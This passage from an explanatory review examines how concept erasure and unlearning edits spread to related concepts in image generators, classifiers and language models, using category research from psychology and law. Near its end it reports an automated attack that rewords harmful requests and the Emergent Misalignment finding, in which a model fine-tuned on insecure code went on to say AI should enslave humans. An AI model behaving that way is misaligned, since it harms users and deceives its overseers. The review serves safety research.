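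They tested this on nine targets with an existing eraser called SPEED. The target still appeared in 46% of pictures on average when the replacement was an empty prompt, 36% when it was always "ground", and 0.5% when the chosen siblings were used. Neighbouring concepts stayed at 91%, 92% and 93% respectively. Using the chosen siblings therefore improved the removal of the target much more than the protection of its neighbours.

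The experiment doesn't compare siblings with parents, because "ground" isn't the parent of any of these targets. Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer. It changed only the replacement for ten targets, and one of its groups combined a broad term, such as "dog" for corgi, with the empty prompt. The table shows how much recognition scores fell relative to the original model.

| Replacement | Loss for the target | Loss for close neighbours |
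|---|---|---|
| Another name for the target | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| Visually similar concept | 10.1% | 2.0% |
| Broad term or empty prompt | 12.9% | 2.6% |
| Sibling | 15.5% | 2.3% |
| Unrelated concept | 25.3% | 4.5% |

Using siblings removed slightly more of the target than using broad terms, and did slightly less damage. For each point that the target lost, its neighbours lost 0.15 points with siblings and 0.20 with broad terms. The advantage is modest and comes from only ten targets.

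It is also unclear what made a concept a "sibling". In this experiment, the dachshund counts as visually similar to the corgi, not as its sibling, but in the main experiment it is the sibling that the method chose to replace the corgi. For "cat", the siblings include the elephant and the giraffe, while the tiger counts as visually similar. The researchers seem to have sorted these concepts more by resemblance than by place in a taxonomy. Their results therefore support choosing a replacement that is moderately similar to the target, but don't show that it must be at the same level.

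### Why "dog" is harder to erase than "corgi"

With an empty prompt as the replacement, dogs still appeared in 97.5% of pictures, but corgis in only 17.5%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that broad concepts might be harder to erase because they take many visual forms, so erasing them depends on more parts of the model.

To test this, they took a model from which they had successfully erased a concept and copied its cross-attention layers into the original model, one at a time. There were 16 such layers. For each, they measured how much the copy reduced the original model's ability to draw the concept, and turned these reductions into shares *p* that add up to 1. The dispersion of the concept is

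*D* = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*) / 16.

If one layer accounts for the whole effect, *D* is 1/16, or about 0.06. If all 16 contribute equally, *D* is 1.

Dispersion was higher for "dog" than for "corgi". Across 100 objects, a concept's dispersion correlated at 0.40 with how much of it survived erasure. Celebrities, who are individuals and so narrower than any category, had an average dispersion of 0.23, compared with 0.63 for objects. They were also much easier to erase. Averaged over several replacements, celebrities kept 7% of their original recognition score and objects kept 81%.

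These results fit the idea that narrower concepts are easier to erase, but others from the same study don't. With the same eraser and the same empty prompt, cats still appeared in 85% of pictures, pigs in 1.5% and bananas in 6%. Like dogs, all three are basic-level categories for most people, so level can't explain why dogs and cats kept appearing while pigs almost disappeared.

One possible reason is frequency, since people photograph and write about their pets constantly, and the researchers didn't control for it. Another is variety, because dogs come in many more recognisable forms than bananas do. The 100 objects include broad names such as "fruit" and "vegetable" as well as "corgi", so the data could help show whether dispersion changes with level, but the published averages combine all the objects.

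### Erasing many members and keeping the parent

If erasing a broad category fails to erase its members, a developer can erase the members one by one. Saha and colleagues found some support for this at a lower level, with variants of a single object. Erasing the 63 variants of an object such as "couch" one after another removed the object more reliably than erasing them all at once.

Many small edits can damage the parent concept, however. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* shows that Stable Diffusion gets worse at drawing "a person" as more celebrities are erased. After 30 concepts under "person" or "bird" were erased, models edited with several of the methods could no longer produce coherent pictures of the parent. The damage spreads upward, but it builds up over many edits, so it is weak evidence of what erasing a single celebrity or kind of bird would do.

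The same paper proposes a way to prevent it. Suppose a layer turns an input *h* into *Wh*. The edit adds a second part, so that the output becomes

*Wh* + *ABh*,

where *A* and *B* are two small tables of weights. The editor chooses *B* so that *Bh* is zero for descriptions of the parent, then freezes *B* and trains only *A*. Whatever *A* turns out to be, the layer's output for the parent stays the same.

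For example, let "bird" be (2, 0, 0) and "jay" be (2, 1, 0), and let *B* keep only the second number, which distinguishes a jay from other birds. Then *B* gives 0 for "bird" and 1 for "jay", so training can change the output for jays without affecting birds in general. With real representations, this protection is only approximate.

The method also erases similar concepts in groups, with one set of weights for everything under the same parent. The researchers removed these features in turn to see what each contributed:

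| Version | Erased concepts still recognised | Other concepts recognised | Match between pictures and parent | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 5.8% | 72.9% | 26.2 | 7.1 MB |
| Without grouping | 6.0% | 72.5% | 26.0 | 28.5 MB |
| Without grouping or protection of the parent | 5.4% | 67.8% | 25.2 | 28.5 MB |

Grouping concepts under a parent cut storage to a quarter and otherwise made almost no difference. Protecting the parent preserved it and other concepts in the same domains somewhat better. This shows that specifying which broader concept to preserve helps, but not that a basic-level parent needs more protection than any other.

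EraseBench tests one case of upward spread that matters directly for safety. Amara and colleagues erased "gun", treated "firearm" as another name for it, and listed "weapon" as a concept to preserve. But they report only a combined score for erasure and preservation, which also covers cases such as erasing nudity while keeping the Venus de Milo. The three methods they report scored between 56 and 63 out of 100. These scores don't show how erasing "gun" affected "weapon", because a model could get such a score by drawing other weapons when asked for "a weapon", or by failing at "weapon" and doing well on the rest.

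## Unlearning in classifiers and language models: damage by distance from the target

Image classifiers avoid some of the problems of comparing erasures in image generators. A classifier gives each image one label from a fixed list, so there is no prompt wording to control for. The standard image datasets also have narrow classes that researchers can sort into broader groups, and a target's siblings are the other classes in its group.

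### Dogs and other mammals

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, trained a network to sort the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, into ten broad groups such as mammals and vehicles. They then tried to make it forget dogs. The network never outputs the word "dog", so its accuracy on dogs is the share of dog pictures that it labels "mammal". These are some of the results on new pictures:

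| Method | Dogs | Other mammals | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 89% | 95% | 93% |
| Gradient ascent | 2% | 17% | 76% |
| DELETE | 0% | 37% | 90% |
| SCRUB | 7% | 82% | 88% |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 3% | 91% | 89% |

Gradient ascent removed the model's ability to recognise dogs and most other mammals, but did much less damage to its recognition of vehicles, furniture and other categories. DELETE and SCRUB, which also train the model to keep its old behaviour on other pictures, did less damage, but still mainly to the other mammals.

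Some of this damage comes from the way the task is set up. Dogs and cats share one output, "mammal", and the task is to make dogs an exception. The easiest way to lower that output for dogs is to lower it for anything similar. The task also mixes sideways spread with upward spread, because a model that no longer calls cats mammals has lost much of the category "mammal" too.

The task also requires more than removing what the model learned from dog pictures. When Cheng and colleagues trained a new model without any dog pictures, it still labelled 63% of the dogs in the original training set as mammals, presumably because they look like other mammals. A model that labels only 2% of them as mammals has in effect learned that dogs are not mammals.

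A second experiment allows a rough comparison of levels. Cheng and colleagues made a similar network unlearn "aquarium fish", one of five classes in the group "fish". Rosch's students treated "fish" as a basic-level word, so "aquarium fish" is probably subordinate, whereas "dog" is basic. If subordinate siblings share more features, the other fish should be damaged more than the other mammals were. With gradient ascent, the fish lost 77 percentage points and the mammals 78. With SCRUB, the fish lost 2 points and the mammals 13. These results don't support the prediction, but they are only weak evidence against it, because each level has only one target and the pictures differ. Gradient ascent also damaged both groups so badly that it left little room for a difference.

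### Separating the target from its siblings

Cheng and colleagues' own method has two stages. The first ignores the siblings. It raises the error on the target, *L*_t, while holding the error on everything outside the group, *L*_o, at its original value *L*_o*. To do this, training minimises

−*L*_t + λ(*L*_o − *L*_o*) + (μ/2)(*L*_o − *L*_o*)².

The program raises λ whenever the outside error gets too high, so nobody has to choose the balance in advance. In the fish experiment, this stage alone seems to have left the model unable to recognise any of the other fish as fish.

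The second stage repairs the damage to the siblings. Ordinary training would follow the siblings' gradient, the direction of weight change that alters their error fastest. The method first removes any part of the gradient that would also change the error on the target or the outside classes. For example, if the target's gradient is (1, 0) and the siblings' is (3, 4), the method keeps only (0, 4). For small steps, error on the siblings then falls while the average error on the target stays the same.

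But the average error can stay constant even when the model partly recovers the target. Suppose two dog pictures each have an error of 5. If the repair lowers one error to 0 and raises the other to 10, the average is still 5, but the model classifies one of the dogs as a mammal again. Cheng and colleagues saw this happen when repairing the siblings also repaired the target pictures that most resembled them. So they added a penalty that sorts the target's errors before and after the repair and averages the squared differences. In the dog example, the penalty would be (5² + 5²)/2, or 25. In the fish experiment, it kept the target forgotten but lowered accuracy on the siblings from 87% to 78%.

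The full method left dogs at 3% and the other mammals at 91%. An editor can therefore avoid heavy damage to siblings, at least in a small classifier and when the editor knows which classes to protect.

Cheng and colleagues also used similarity to choose which pictures to protect. For each target picture, they found the 20 most similar remaining pictures, then protected the tenth of the collection that came up most often. This worked about as well as using the official groups, so the editor doesn't need a taxonomy to choose them.

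They applied the same method to a text classifier that had learned to pass toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal, aiming to correct this without flagging harmless sentences about the same people. The share of new toxic sentences that the model wrongly passed fell from 78% to 14%, while accuracy on the harmless ones fell from 95% to 86%. A competing method, SalUn, reduced the share of toxic sentences passed to 12%, but accuracy on the harmless ones fell to 58%. The two kinds of sentence share a subject but aren't siblings in any ordinary taxonomy, so this entanglement isn't limited to categories of things.

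### Changing the picture instead of the model

Chakrabarti and Baranwal (2026), in *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE*, alter the pictures a classifier receives and leave its weights unchanged. For each narrow class, they work out which small changes to the pixels would most increase the model's error, and average them into one pattern. To make the model forget cockroaches, they add the cockroach pattern to a picture and subtract the average pattern of the other insects. They do this only when the model's first guess is "insect".

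They also used Tiny ImageNet, but with 40 groups instead of ten. The table gives averages over many targets, and the last column includes the siblings.

| Method | Target | Siblings | All classes except the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before forgetting | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| ERASE | 15% | 69% | 83% |
| Knowledge distillation | 14% | 71% | 71% |
| Gradient ascent with training on the rest | 11% | 65% | 67% |
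| DELETE | 0% | 9% | 34% |

ERASE did almost no damage outside the target's group, mostly because it leaves a picture alone unless the model first assigns it to that group. The sharp boundary therefore isn't evidence of a boundary inside the model. The siblings still lost 15 points, even though the method subtracts a pattern to protect them. The model also retains all its information about the target, so someone with access to the weights may be able to recover it.

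DELETE kept 90% accuracy on non-mammal classes in Cheng and colleagues' test but only 34% on the remaining classes here, although both used the same image dataset. Differences between studies can be larger than any plausible effect of concept level, so levels have to be compared within one study.

### Damage by similarity, with or without a taxonomy

Handwritten digits show the same pattern of damage, although no narrower category includes 4 and 9 but excludes 6. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, made a classifier forget the digit 9 and compared it with one trained without any 9s. The digits closest to 9 in the model's representations lost the most accuracy.

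They also proved a version of this for a simple linear model. When gradient ascent removes one example *x*_f, the extra squared error on another example *x*_q, compared with retraining, is approximately proportional to

(*x*_q · *x*_f)².

This is the square of the overlap that determines spread in a linear model. In the toy world of eight kinds, a Labrador shares four features with a Pekingese and one with a bird. An edit to "Labrador" changes the Pekingese's score four times as much as the bird's, but under the formula the Pekingese's extra error is 16 times the bird's. Squaring the overlap can therefore make gradual spread look as if it stops at the edge of a category, as abrupt changes in a model's answers can.

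Dolgova and Stich trace much of the damage to unsuitable training targets. Some methods give the forgotten pictures random labels, but a model retrained without those pictures wouldn't answer at random, as shown by the dogs that still looked like mammals. Learning the random labels also causes errors on similar pictures. In their theory, further training on the remaining data can correct the model's answers on the examples used without fully correcting them on similar new ones, so a test on the same examples would miss some of the damage. They had more success when they replaced the random labels with the answers of a small model trained only on remaining pictures similar to the forgotten ones.

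Here, two inputs are similar if the model represents them alike. *Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026) reports that making a classifier forget tigers in sketches also made it forget them in photographs, clip art and paintings, and made it worse at recognizing the classes that looked most like tigers. A sketch and a photograph of a tiger have few pixels in common, but a classifier trained to give them the same label probably represents them alike.

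### The same decline in language models

*PreUnlearn* tested three unlearning methods on two language models, using 100 sets of Wikipedia passages on ten topics. It measured damage by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. When Llama 3.1 8B unlearned a set by gradient ascent, perplexity rose to 5.2 times its original value on the target passages, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic and 2.4 times on passages about other topics.

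The order was the same for both models and all three methods. On multiple-choice questions, though, accuracy fell by 9.3 points for the target, 3.6 for the same topic and 2.9 for other topics. The small gap between the same topic and other topics suggests that much of the damage beyond the target was general.

Simple features of the texts, measured before any unlearning, predicted much of the damage. For Llama and gradient ascent, the best predictor explained about 80% of the variation in damage on topics not used to fit it. The most useful features compared the two sets of passages, such as how far apart they were in meaning.

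### RippleBench and the ripple curve

Three layers are too coarse to show where damage fades. Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, replace them with a continuous scale. They first define the loss for a concept *c* as

Δ(*c*) = *U*(original model, *c*) − *U*(edited model, *c*),

where *U* is the share of questions about *c* that the model answers correctly. The ripple effect at distance *x* is the average of Δ over all concepts at that distance from the target. If the original model answers 70% of the questions at some distance and the edited one 55%, the ripple effect there is 15 points. Plotting it against distance gives a ripple curve.

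They started from WMDP-Bio, a test of 1,273 questions about knowledge relevant to biological weapons:

1. A language model named the main topic of each question, which gave 584 topics.
2. For each topic, a search program listed the 1,000 Wikipedia articles with the most similar embeddings.
3. The language model extracted facts from each article and wrote five multiple-choice questions about them, for a total of 352,961 different questions.

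Rinberg and colleagues then tested Llama 3 8B before and after applying each of eight unlearning methods. Before unlearning, the model was about equally accurate at every distance. All eight methods lowered accuracy most near the target, and with nearly all of them accuracy recovered farther away. With ELM, which trains a model to imitate one that lacks the knowledge, accuracy recovered smoothly with distance. GradDiff, a form of gradient ascent that also trains on material to keep, and TAR, which is designed to resist later retraining, caused large losses at every distance.

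The researchers repeated the test on Mistral 7B, Zephyr 7B and Yi 34B and got nearly the same curves for the same method. They conclude that a ripple curve depends on the unlearning method more than on the model. But they repeated the test with only two of the eight methods, ELM on all three models and RMU on Zephyr alone.

If this holds more widely, it would help explain why studies disagree about unlearning. Luo and colleagues found that unlearning usually failed to spread beyond its target, but they used a different method, ReLearn. A comparison of levels should also use several methods, since a pattern found with one may not appear with another.

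### The gap next to the target

The edited models did much worse on the original WMDP questions than on RippleBench questions about the closest topics. Their accuracy fell much less even on new questions about the same topics. Rinberg and colleagues call this the "bomb-next-door" gap, and think that current methods suppress particular wordings more than the concepts behind them. A developer who uses only the original test could therefore overestimate how much the model has forgotten.

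This explanation is reasonable, but the two sets of questions differ in content as well as wording. WMDP's questions cover specialist knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, while the new questions come from encyclopedia articles. A model that has lost the specialist knowledge but can still answer the encyclopedia questions may be what the developer wanted.

Whether the gap is a failure also depends on how the neighbour relates to the target. Among the articles closest to the 2001 anthrax attacks, the benchmark doesn't distinguish "Anthrax weaponization", which a safety edit should probably affect, from "2003 ricin letters", which is about a separate case.

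### Re-analysing the data by level

RippleBench doesn't record whether a neighbour is broader than the target, narrower or at the same level. For influenza B virus, the closest group contains the broader topic "Influenza", the sibling "Influenza A virus" and "H3N2", which is a kind of influenza A.

The questions and code are public, as are the unlearned models, so other researchers could add this information:

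1. Keep the topics that are kinds of things, such as viruses, bacteria and toxins. Leave out events like the anthrax attacks and processes like gene transfer.
2. Use a biological or chemical taxonomy to mark each neighbour as a child, parent, sibling or more distant relative of the topic.
3. Calculate the loss Δ for each neighbour.
4. Compare children with siblings that are equally similar to the topic, equally common in text and equally easy for the original model.

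The correct answer is B or C for 82% of the questions, so a badly damaged model would score 44% if it always chose C but only 10% if it always chose A. Shuffling the order of the answers would fix this. Each article has only five questions, so one changed answer moves its score by 20 points, and the analysis would have to pool many articles. The distances are also rough. When people judged which of two articles was closer to a topic, they agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time if one was in the top ten and the other far away, but only at chance if both were far away.

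A more basic limit is that each method removed the whole area of dangerous biology at once. The 584 topics come from the test questions and don't correspond to separate edits. An article far from one topic may be close to another, and each question appears at nearly eight different places on average, so the re-analysis should measure distance to the nearest topic. It could show whether damage follows the taxonomy, but not whether damage spreads differently when the target is broad rather than narrow.

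To test whether a basic level predicts how far edits spread, researchers would have to make separate edits to concepts such as "animal", "dog" and "Labrador", and build a set of questions around each. The RippleBench software can build these question sets for any topic.

### Similar gradients

RippleBench takes its distances from a separate embedding program, which may not judge similarity as the edited model does. The gradients of the edited model are closer to the cause of the damage. Let *g*_e be the gradient of the error on the target and *g*_j the gradient of the error on another item. A step of gradient ascent with size η changes the weights by η*g*_e, and so changes the error on the other item by approximately

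η(*g*_e · *g*_j).

For one small step, similar gradients therefore predict damage almost by definition. Real unlearning takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, tested whether the prediction holds over a full unlearning run. They had a language model unlearn the private details of some people in a collection of company emails, and measured how much it also forgot about other people. This additional forgetting correlated with gradient similarity at 0.73 for gradient ascent and 0.55 for NPO, a gentler method. It was almost uncorrelated (about −0.05) with a person's links in a graph of who had emailed whom.

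The model ignored a structure that people would find meaningful, but this doesn't necessarily count against accounts based on human categories, because an email network isn't a taxonomy. Two colleagues who email each other every day may have nothing else in common, whereas two breeds of dog share most of their features. Chen and colleagues contrast personal details, which they regard as isolated facts, with general knowledge, where they expect forgetting to follow meaning.

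For kinds of things, gradient similarity is the more likely mechanism by which edits spread. In Sobotka and colleagues' work, invented entities that shared more properties had more similar representations, and in a linear model similar representations produce similar gradients. An edit to one dog would then affect other dogs even if the model used no category for dogs.

If gradient similarity is the whole explanation, the taxonomy should not improve predictions of damage once the gradients are known. A child and a sibling whose gradients are equally similar to the target's should be damaged equally. The correlation of 0.55 explains only about 30% of the variation, so other influences are possible, but the email data contain no evidence that category membership is one of them.

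Category levels could still help predict damage, because a developer can see that a pistol is a kind of gun without calculating anything. Researchers could look for the predicted sharp drop at the edge of the basic category before editing a model, by comparing the gradients for "Labrador" with those for other dogs, other animals and vehicles.

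## Categories of harm: whether they have a basic level, and how broad edits behave

Most of the evidence about levels comes from dogs, vehicles and other things a person can point at, but safety teams often want to edit other kinds of categories. "Weapon" is a category of objects, but "fraud" and "hate speech" are categories of acts, which have no outlines to compare. Zeifert (2022) points out in *Basic Level Categorisation and the Law* that Rosch and colleagues didn't mean their account to cover abstract categories such as causality or democracy.

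### A weaker basic level for events

Fraud, robbery and harassment are events, and psychologists have looked for a basic level among ordinary events. Rifkin (1985), in *Evidence of a basic level in event taxonomies*, built nine taxonomies from people's answers, then had people list attributes at three levels. They listed significantly more attributes for middle categories than for broad ones, but not significantly more for narrow categories than for middle ones. Earlier work on furniture had found the same pattern.

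Later experiments agreed on some measures but not others. People listed many more actions for middle-level events than for broad ones. They recognised fastest that an action belonged to an event when the event was given its middle-level name, and they mostly chose middle-level names for short stories. But when they rated how similar the stories were, event categories were most distinct from neighbouring ones at the broad level, whereas object categories are most distinct at the middle level. Events therefore seem to have a basic level, but it is less sharp and less stable than the one for objects.

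The basic level also varies between languages. *Specificity at the basic level in event taxonomies* describes Maniq, a language of southern Thailand, whose basic verbs for eating and drinking are highly specific. Everyone eats and drinks, so the events themselves can't fully explain where the basic level falls. If a language model has a preferred level for kinds of fraud, it may have learned that level from English vocabulary.

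### Categories that people make for a purpose

Many categories of harm don't look like natural groupings. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied categories that people form to reach a goal, such as things to take from a burning house. Children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket all belong to that category but have little in common, and the dog has far more in common with mammals outside it. Rosch's account relies on clusters of features that occur together, and ad hoc categories cut across those clusters.

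In one experiment, people read a list of a category's members and named the category. For a typical ad hoc category, twelve people gave nearly six different answers between them. When people first read a scenario that supplied the goal, the number fell to about two. People didn't need a scenario to name ordinary categories such as fruit.

Ad hoc categories still have good and bad examples, but family resemblance doesn't determine which examples are good. Barsalou found that the typical examples of "things not to eat on a diet" are those with the most calories, because calories matter to the dieter's goal.

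Information that would help a stalker is a category of this kind. It could include a home address, a gym timetable and a holiday photograph with a street sign in the background. The best example is whatever locates the person most precisely, even if it barely resembles the rest. An edit that spreads by similarity from home addresses would probably reach a restaurant's address, which is harmless, before the photograph. The biosecurity topics in RippleBench have a similar problem, since a virus, a past attack and a laboratory technique belong together mainly because of what someone could do with the knowledge.

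Such categories can become familiar with use. Barsalou reports that after working with some ad hoc categories repeatedly for a week, people tracked how many members they had seen as accurately as they did for ordinary categories. Safety training might have a similar effect on a model by presenting very different requests as members of one forbidden group.

### Broad words in the law

Legislators, who have been writing rules about harm for much longer than AI developers, usually write them with superordinate words, such as "firearms" rather than "pistols", "shotguns" and "rifles", or "vehicles" rather than "cars" and "bicycles". Zeifert argues that this gives the law the scope it needs but makes borderline cases much more common. People know a great deal about what dogs look like and do, but the members of a category like "vehicle" mostly share a function, so a judge has to consider what an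 object is for.

The Polish criminal code, for instance, mentions a "firearm, knife, or any other similarly dangerous object". Courts have counted a heated iron and Rottweilers as dangerous objects, but not a cold iron or a car. They have disagreed about hammers, knuckle-dusters and pieces of glass. Some courts said that only an object's constant properties should matter, but then relied on how the attacker had used it.

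A safety edit to "weapon" would also have to handle hammers, which are weapons only in some contexts. If the model represents a hammer by what hammers usually are, no change to that representation can be right for both a carpentry manual and an assault. The edit has to depend on the context. Atypical members such as penguins pose a different problem, since a penguin is a bird in every context.

Another difficulty is that an example can stand for its own category or a broader one. A Polish road sign that warns of farm animals shows a cow, because no single picture looks like farm animals in general. Zeifert notes that a crossed-out dog can mean either "no dogs" or "no pets", and both kinds of sign exist. If a developer uses examples of guns to teach a model to avoid weapons, the model may likewise learn to avoid all weapons or only guns.

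### A gun and a lie

The hierarchy from "weapon" through "gun" to "AK-47" is close to the taxonomies that psychologists tested. Weapons share a use, at most. "Gun" adds many features, including a barrel, a trigger, ammunition and a way of holding and aiming it. "AK-47" adds a few details, such as the curved magazine. Zeifert treats "pistol", "shotgun" and "rifle" as the basic terms, one step below "gun", so it is debatable exactly which level is basic. But features do cluster in a middle region, so the prediction that an edit's spread drops sharply at the edge of that region applies here too.

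Deception has no such line. A phishing email is a lie, a fraud and an impersonation at once, and none of these categories sits wholly inside another. A surprise party also involves deception. People can divide deceptions by means, motive or victim, and each division cuts across the others.

Category utility shows how this affects the middle level. Suppose that deceptions differ in three independent ways. Each is spoken or written, for money or not, and aimed at a stranger or an acquaintance. If the eight resulting kinds are equally common, each of the six features occurs in half of all deceptions, and the guessing score without any category is 6(1/2)² = 1.5.

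| Category | *P*(*c*) | Guessing score once the category is known | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written deception | 1/2 | 1 + 4(1/2)² = 2 | 0.25 |
| Written deception for money | 1/4 | 2 + 2(1/2)² = 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Written deception of a stranger for money | 1/8 | 3 | 0.19 |

The broad and middle categories tie. There are three equally good ways to make the first division, so no tree is better than another. If a linear model had one unit for each feature, an edit to one kind would reach three others at 0.67, three more at 0.33 and the last not at all, so the effect would fade in even steps with no boundary.

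Real deceptions are unlikely to be this tidy, and some combinations of features must be much more common than others. "Phishing" may have a name because its features so often occur together. But for much of this domain it isn't clear which concepts are children of the target and which are siblings, so it is hard to tell downward spread from sideways spread.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm in one model

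In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) studied the structure of Llama 3.1 8B's internal representations of harm. They used 55 subtypes of harm from an existing dataset, including weapons, data theft, employment scams and racial hate. For each subtype, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal state, to tell ten harmful prompts from ten ordinary ones. The probes were right about 90% of the time on held-out data. Each probe also gives a direction in the model's representations along which prompts of that subtype differ from ordinary prompts.

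The researchers then counted how many dimensions the 55 directions really need. They split the directions into patterns by singular value decomposition, the method that Saxe and colleagues applied to items and features, and found the smallest number of patterns *m* for which

(*s*₁² + … + *s*_m²) / (*s*₁² + … + *s*₅₅²) ≥ 0.95,

where *s*₁ is the strength of the strongest pattern, *s*₂ of the next, and so on. In every layer but one, *m* was 1, so the 55 directions were nearly the same direction.

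The model might have only one concept of harm and hardly distinguish between the subtypes. If that were right, the level of a harm category wouldn't matter, because editing any category would change all of them.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because all 55 probes distinguish harmful prompts from ordinary ones. Each should therefore pick up whatever harmful prompts have in common, along with any difference in style between the two datasets. Separate probes trained to distinguish corgis, poodles and greyhounds from tax forms would also agree closely, even in a model that never confuses the breeds.

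The researchers' measure can find only one dimension even when a classifier could separate all 55 subtypes. Suppose each subtype's direction is the sum of a shared part of length 5 and a part of length 1 that belongs to that subtype alone, at right angles to all the other parts. The squared lengths of the 55 directions add up to 55 × (25 + 1) = 1,430. The strongest pattern accounts for 55 × 25 + 1 = 1,376 of this, or 96%, so by this measure the directions have one dimension.

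The words that the probes responded to most strongly also suggest that the probes had learned something general. In a collection of web text, the weapons probe at one layer and the data-theft probe at another shared nine of their top ten words. The shared words included "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman", and neither list had much to do with weapons or stolen data.

Shah and colleagues also sorted the directions into clusters and compared them with the broader groups in the dataset. The average agreement was 0.0003, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, and the highest in any layer was 0.07. This result is harder to dismiss because the clustering program uses only the differences between directions, so the part they share can't have hidden the groups. Still, a probe trained only to separate weapons prompts from ordinary ones can succeed without learning how weapons differ from data theft,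 and ten prompts are very few to learn it from. Probes trained to tell one kind of harm from another would be a much better test.

### Removing harm and steering away from it

Shah and colleagues also used the directions to edit the model at five layers. One edit removed all 55 directions from the model's representations, and another removed only the main one. With either edit, the number of safe answers to 100 harmful prompts rose from 89 to 91, which could easily be chance. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 55% to 51% with the first edit and rose to 60% with the second, so differences of a few points on that test may not mean much either.

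Steering along the main direction worked far better. At the best setting, all 100 answers were safe, with a small loss on the knowledge test. Steering changes a representation differently from removal. If a representation is (3, 4), where the first number is its position on the harm direction, removal changes it to (0, 4), which is neutral on that direction and otherwise unchanged. Steering with a strength of 5 subtracts 5 from the first number, giving (−2, 4), which is well past neutral. The program then rescales this result to the length of the original representation.

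Removing a probe's direction also left most of the information in place. A new probe for the same subtype was still right about 87% of the time. The model therefore represents harm in more than one direction, despite what the first count suggested.

Steering has other limits. Against an automated attack that keeps rewording harmful requests, steering cut the attacker's success rate from 94% to 50% in Llama. In Qwen2 7B, the rate was 100% with or without steering. The researchers used another model, Llama Guard 3, to judge the answers to the 100 harmful prompts. One of its eleven categories, "non-violent crimes", is as broad as any category in a statute.

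This broad edit seems to have reached many members of its category, whereas erasing "vehicle" from an image generator hardly affected cars. One likely reason is that the erasers started from the word "vehicle", while the main harm direction came from examples of 55 subtypes. That direction is therefore close to an average of the members, and a linear model predicts full downward spread on average in that case. Typical members should still respond more than atypical ones, but the published scores aren't broken down by subtype, so a developer couldn't tell whether employment scams responded as well as weapons did.

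Broad directions can also respond to harmless uses of a word. One probe gave "weapons" a score of 0.92 out of 1 in a sentence about a chef sharpening kitchen knives and "other cooking weapons". The word "threat" scored 0.85 in a weather report. These scores don't measure the effects of an edit, but an edit built on similar directions could well disturb the same sentences.

### From one harm to another

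Editing one kind of harm and measuring another tests more directly whether the two are separate. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) did this by pruning, or setting chosen weights to zero. The researchers found the weights that mattered for one kind of harm, using data that excluded a second kind, then pruned them and tested the model on the second kind. They disabled the model's usual refusals during the tests, so more refusals couldn't explain a fall in harmful output.

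Pruning the weights for any one category of harm substantially reduced harmful output in the others. The sets of weights pruned for different categories also overlapped. The researchers measured overlap as the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either, so two sets of 100 weights with 50 in common would score 50/150, or 0.33. In Qwen2.5 14B, the overlap was substantial between malware and physical harm, but close to zero between a harmful category and trivia questions.

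Malware and physical harm have little in common as topics, so this is good evidence that something else links them. The trivia comparison is less informative, because trivia answers are short facts, while harmful answers are often long instructions. Harmless instructions, such as how to repair a bicycle, would be a closer comparison.

The same study found that alignment training makes these weights easier to separate from the rest of the model. We would expect this if safety training turns a loose collection of forbidden things into an established category, much as a week of practice did for Barsalou's participants. If so, "harm" is partly a product of training, unlike "dog", which reflects how features cluster in the world.

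Models recognise some harms more easily than others, even when the harms share a mechanism. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that work from a first-person view, and divided harm into six types. Most of the open models and both closed ones understood sexual harm worst, and psychological harm was often second worst. The models generally did better on physical, financial and privacy harms. All six types are about equally broad, so level doesn't explain this variation, and any comparison of broad and narrow harms would have to allow for it.

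### When a narrow change spreads everywhere

Training that adds a behaviour, instead of removing one, can also affect a model far beyond the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans and by giving malicious advice. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The 2026 *Nature* version reports rates of up to 50% in some models.

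Insecure code and malicious advice are both things that someone who wished the user harm might produce, so they share a category defined by purpose. Neither is a kind of the other, and they aren't siblings under any category that people would normally use to sort texts by subject. In a taxonomy of objects, a comparable result would be an edit to "AK-47" that also changed the model's answers about soup.

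One of the controls supports this reading. Betley and colleagues trained another copy on the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer-security class. That model didn't become broadly misaligned. The apparent intention behind the answer seems to have mattered, since the code's subject and its similarity to other texts were the same in both cases.

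Representations could still explain the spread if they include something like intention. Suppose an edit acted on vectors like the invented harm directions, which have a shared part of length 5 and a private part of length 1. By the overlap formula, 25/26 of the change to one harm, or about 96%, would carry over to any other, although the model could still tell every kind of harm apart. The calculation doesn't use category levels, and a change to insecure code would spread equally to every other harm.

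The actual effect was much patchier than that, since most of the model's answers stayed normal. The effects of training a model to do something harmful may also spread differently from the effects of training it to stop. But a developer who makes a narrow change that involves harm can't rely on a taxonomy of subjects to decide what to test afterwards. Tests limited to programming questions would have missed most of what Betley and colleagues found.
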